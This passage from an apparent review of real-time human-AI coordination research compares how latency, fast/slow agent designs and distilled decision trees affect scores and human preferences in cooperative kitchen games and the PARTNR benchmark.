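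The results from PARTNR suggest that delay mattered a lot. In the automated tests, the 70B model took 4.55 seconds per decision and the smaller, fine-tuned model took 0.53 seconds. With a simulated partner, where the step count leaves out thinking time, the two models needed about the same number of steps on the validation tasks. With real people, the fine-tuned model needed over 800 fewer steps than the 70B model. On the test tasks, it also did better with people, despite a lower success rate with a simulated partner (51%, compared with 63%). The models differ in training as well as speed, so a cleaner test would repeat the experiment with the fine-tuned model slowed to 4.55 seconds per decision.

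### A fast model guided by a slow one

One remedy is to let a quick policy act while a slower model thinks. Liu, Yu and colleagues introduced this design for live play with people in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*. Their agent, HLA, has three layers:

- The Slow Mind, GPT-3.5, works out what the person's messages mean, replies, and checks whether the agent has done what the person asked.
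- The Fast Mind, a compressed version of Llama 2 13B, chooses among 21 high-level actions such as "chop lettuce".
- The Executor, ordinary code, finds the route and makes the moves.

Suppose the person asks for two chopped onions and then says "one more". The Fast Mind starts acting on those words at once. When the Slow Mind infers that the person means one more chopped onion, the Fast Mind switches to that instruction.

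The Fast Mind's choice of action also depends on values the designers wrote by hand. For each action, the code in effect adds the logarithm of the model's probability to α*V*, where *V* is the action's value for completing orders, and picks the action with the highest total. The weight α is small while a request is open, so that the agent follows it, and larger afterwards.

Sixty volunteers tested HLA, 15 in each of four kitchens. After practising with every agent, each person played one scored round with HLA and one with each of two reduced versions. The table gives response times in seconds, measured in a separate test, and the average scores with the volunteers.

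| Agent | Time to choose an action | Time per move | Ring | Partition | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Mind only | 4.16 | 0.61 | 81 | 33 | 102 | 61 |
| Fast Mind only | 2.30 | 0.28 | 93 | 58 | 104 | 71 |
| HLA | 1.07 | 0.08 | 114 | 100 | 130 | 117 |

Players in this game make about three moves a second, so a person can make 12 moves while the slow version chooses one action. Only 27% of that version's attempts to serve a soup were useful, compared with 100% for HLA. Actions counted as useless include those that were never possible as well as those that came too late.

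The slow version sometimes understood requests as well as HLA did. In a test without volunteers, both carried out 70% of ambiguous requests within a minute, though the slow version took 40 seconds on average and HLA took 28. Speed doesn't explain all of HLA's lead, however, because the slow version also lacked the hand-written values.

Volunteers preferred HLA to both reduced versions. In the scored rounds, its lead over the slow version was as much as 50 percentage points.

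### Guessing the person's strategy without talk

*DPMT* (Li, Ding et al., 2025) also pairs a fast model with a slower one, but without conversation. While a small model picks actions, GPT-4o uses the person's behaviour to estimate three things, each building on the last: what the person knows about recipes, orders and tools; whether they prefer to complete whole orders or share them out; and what they intend to do next. The small model receives these estimates in its prompt.

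In a first test, a human player followed a fixed strategy. DPMT averaged 121, 101 and 104 points in three of HLA's kitchens, compared with 99, 60 and 87 for HLA without messages. Without the guesses, DPMT scored 44, 23 and 9. This drop shows that the small model depends on the slow model's output, but not that the output has to be about the partner, because removing the guesses removes everything the slow model contributes. The choice of slow model also affects the score. With Qwen-72B in place of GPT-4o, DPMT scored 100 in the Ring kitchen, about the same as HLA.

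Thirty people then played 90-second games as they liked. DPMT again had the highest average score in every kitchen. On a questionnaire about skill, smooth teamwork and understanding of the partner, it averaged 4.0 to 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 to 3.2 for HLA. HLA's Slow Mind mainly interprets messages, so HLA is at a disadvantage in a game without them. Li and colleagues do not report response times in seconds.

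*Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DPT-Agent, whose fast part is a finite-state machine instead of a language model. The machine is a set of hand-written rules that always has a next action ready. A language model infers the person's habits, writes them down, and occasionally overrides the rules with a line of code, such as an instruction to put out any fire. The design helped slow reasoning models most. With scripted partners, o3-mini at high effort scored 55 in DPT-Agent and −43 under ReAct, a standard way of prompting a model to reason and then act. Scores can be negative because missed orders lose points.

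The researchers' experiment with people did not include an agent that used only the rules, so it is harder to say how much the language model adds to them. In their kitchen tests without people, the rules alone beat every language model that chose its own actions.

### Taking the language model out of the game

A language model can also do all its reasoning before play. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (June 2026) had GPT-4o write two decision trees, one that predicts what the partner is doing and one that uses that prediction to choose an action. Code runs the trees in Overcooked-AI with a practice partner, then the model reads the log, finds a branch that caused a problem and rewrites it. The system repeats this for ten rounds, keeping each new version if it scores at least as well as the old one, and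 the result is an ordinary program.

In one run, the original tree sent an empty-handed cook to fetch a dish whenever a soup was ready. The revised branch sent the cook for an onion if a pot still had room. With this and other repairs, the average score rose from 160 to 187.

The finished program's response time was 97.1% lower than the average of ProAgent and CausalPlan, which call a model during play. It also needed 77.7% fewer model calls, counting those used to write the trees. With six types of program as partners, including one that imitates human play, it scored 182 in Cramped Room from the first starting position, against 171 for ProAgent and 175 for CausalPlan. In Forced Coordination it scored only 63 and 36 from the two positions, partly because a tree can become too closely fitted to the way its practice partner hands things over.

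Twenty volunteers then played with the trees in real time. The researchers left out ProAgent because it was too slow for live play, although it can play with an imitator. The full version had the highest average score with people in all five kitchens, but a variant that ignored the prediction when choosing actions had done slightly better with program partners in three of the five. The study did not ask participants to rate the agents.

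### Scores and preferences

People don't always prefer the agent that scores highest. In DPT-Agent's human study, which used GPT-4o-mini as the language model, 68 valid participants ranked four agents. An agent got 4 points for each first place and 1 for each last place. The table compares DPT-Agent with and without its guesses about the person it plays with.

| Kitchen | Score with guesses | Score without | Preference points with | Preference points without |
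|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Counter Circuit | 112 | 103 | 101 | 91 |
| New Asymmetric Advantages | 161 | 152 | 89 | 95 |

In the second kitchen, people slightly preferred the lower-scoring version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people like partners who do more of the work, since this version did 62% of it and the other did 59%. Each score in this kitchen has a standard error of about 8 points, so neither the difference in scores nor the mismatch between scores and preferences is well established.

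An earlier experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), reported in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, also had 68 valid participants. Each played three games with an agent that modelled the person and three with one that did not. Modelling the person made no significant difference to the team's best score, but participants felt that the agent understood them better.

The same experiment varied who could send messages. Teams that could not send any averaged about 179 points in their best games, and teams in which both players could send messages averaged about 164. Participants had to steer with the keyboard and click on messages with the mouse, whereas HLA's players could speak aloud. Most participants in this experiment sent fewer than one message per game, so the result may reflect this way of communicating more than communication in general.

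Ratings may also partly reflect the result of the game. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), participants who won rated their trust in their AI teammate at 3.36, compared with 2.44 for those who did not win. DPMT's higher ratings may therefore partly reflect its higher scores.

In the broader literature on cooperative agents, people often prefer the agents that score higher. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports that its agent averaged 476 points with 66 people, against 370 for the next best agent, and that 73% of them ranked it first. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested TALENTS, the trained agent from the burrito kitchen, with 119 people. TALENTS scored higher than both of the other agents, and its lead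 can't come from faster moves because the agents were limited to the speed of an average player. People also rated it above one of the two for trust and smooth teamwork.

The studies of language-model players are mostly smaller. HLA's scores come from one round per person with each agent, and in the Quick kitchen their standard deviation was 45 points, more than the value of two orders. All of DPT-Agent's participants were university students, and 26 of DPMT's 30 were men. The kitchen games lasted a few minutes at most, too short to show whether people learn to work around a partner's delay, hand over more work as they come to trust it, or stop relying on it after repeated mistakes. People could also see everything their partner did in these kitchens. PARTNR, where the partner may be in another room, did not ask people which robot they would rather work with. Pairs of people did well in PARTNR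 and had almost perfect scores in Collab-Overcooked.
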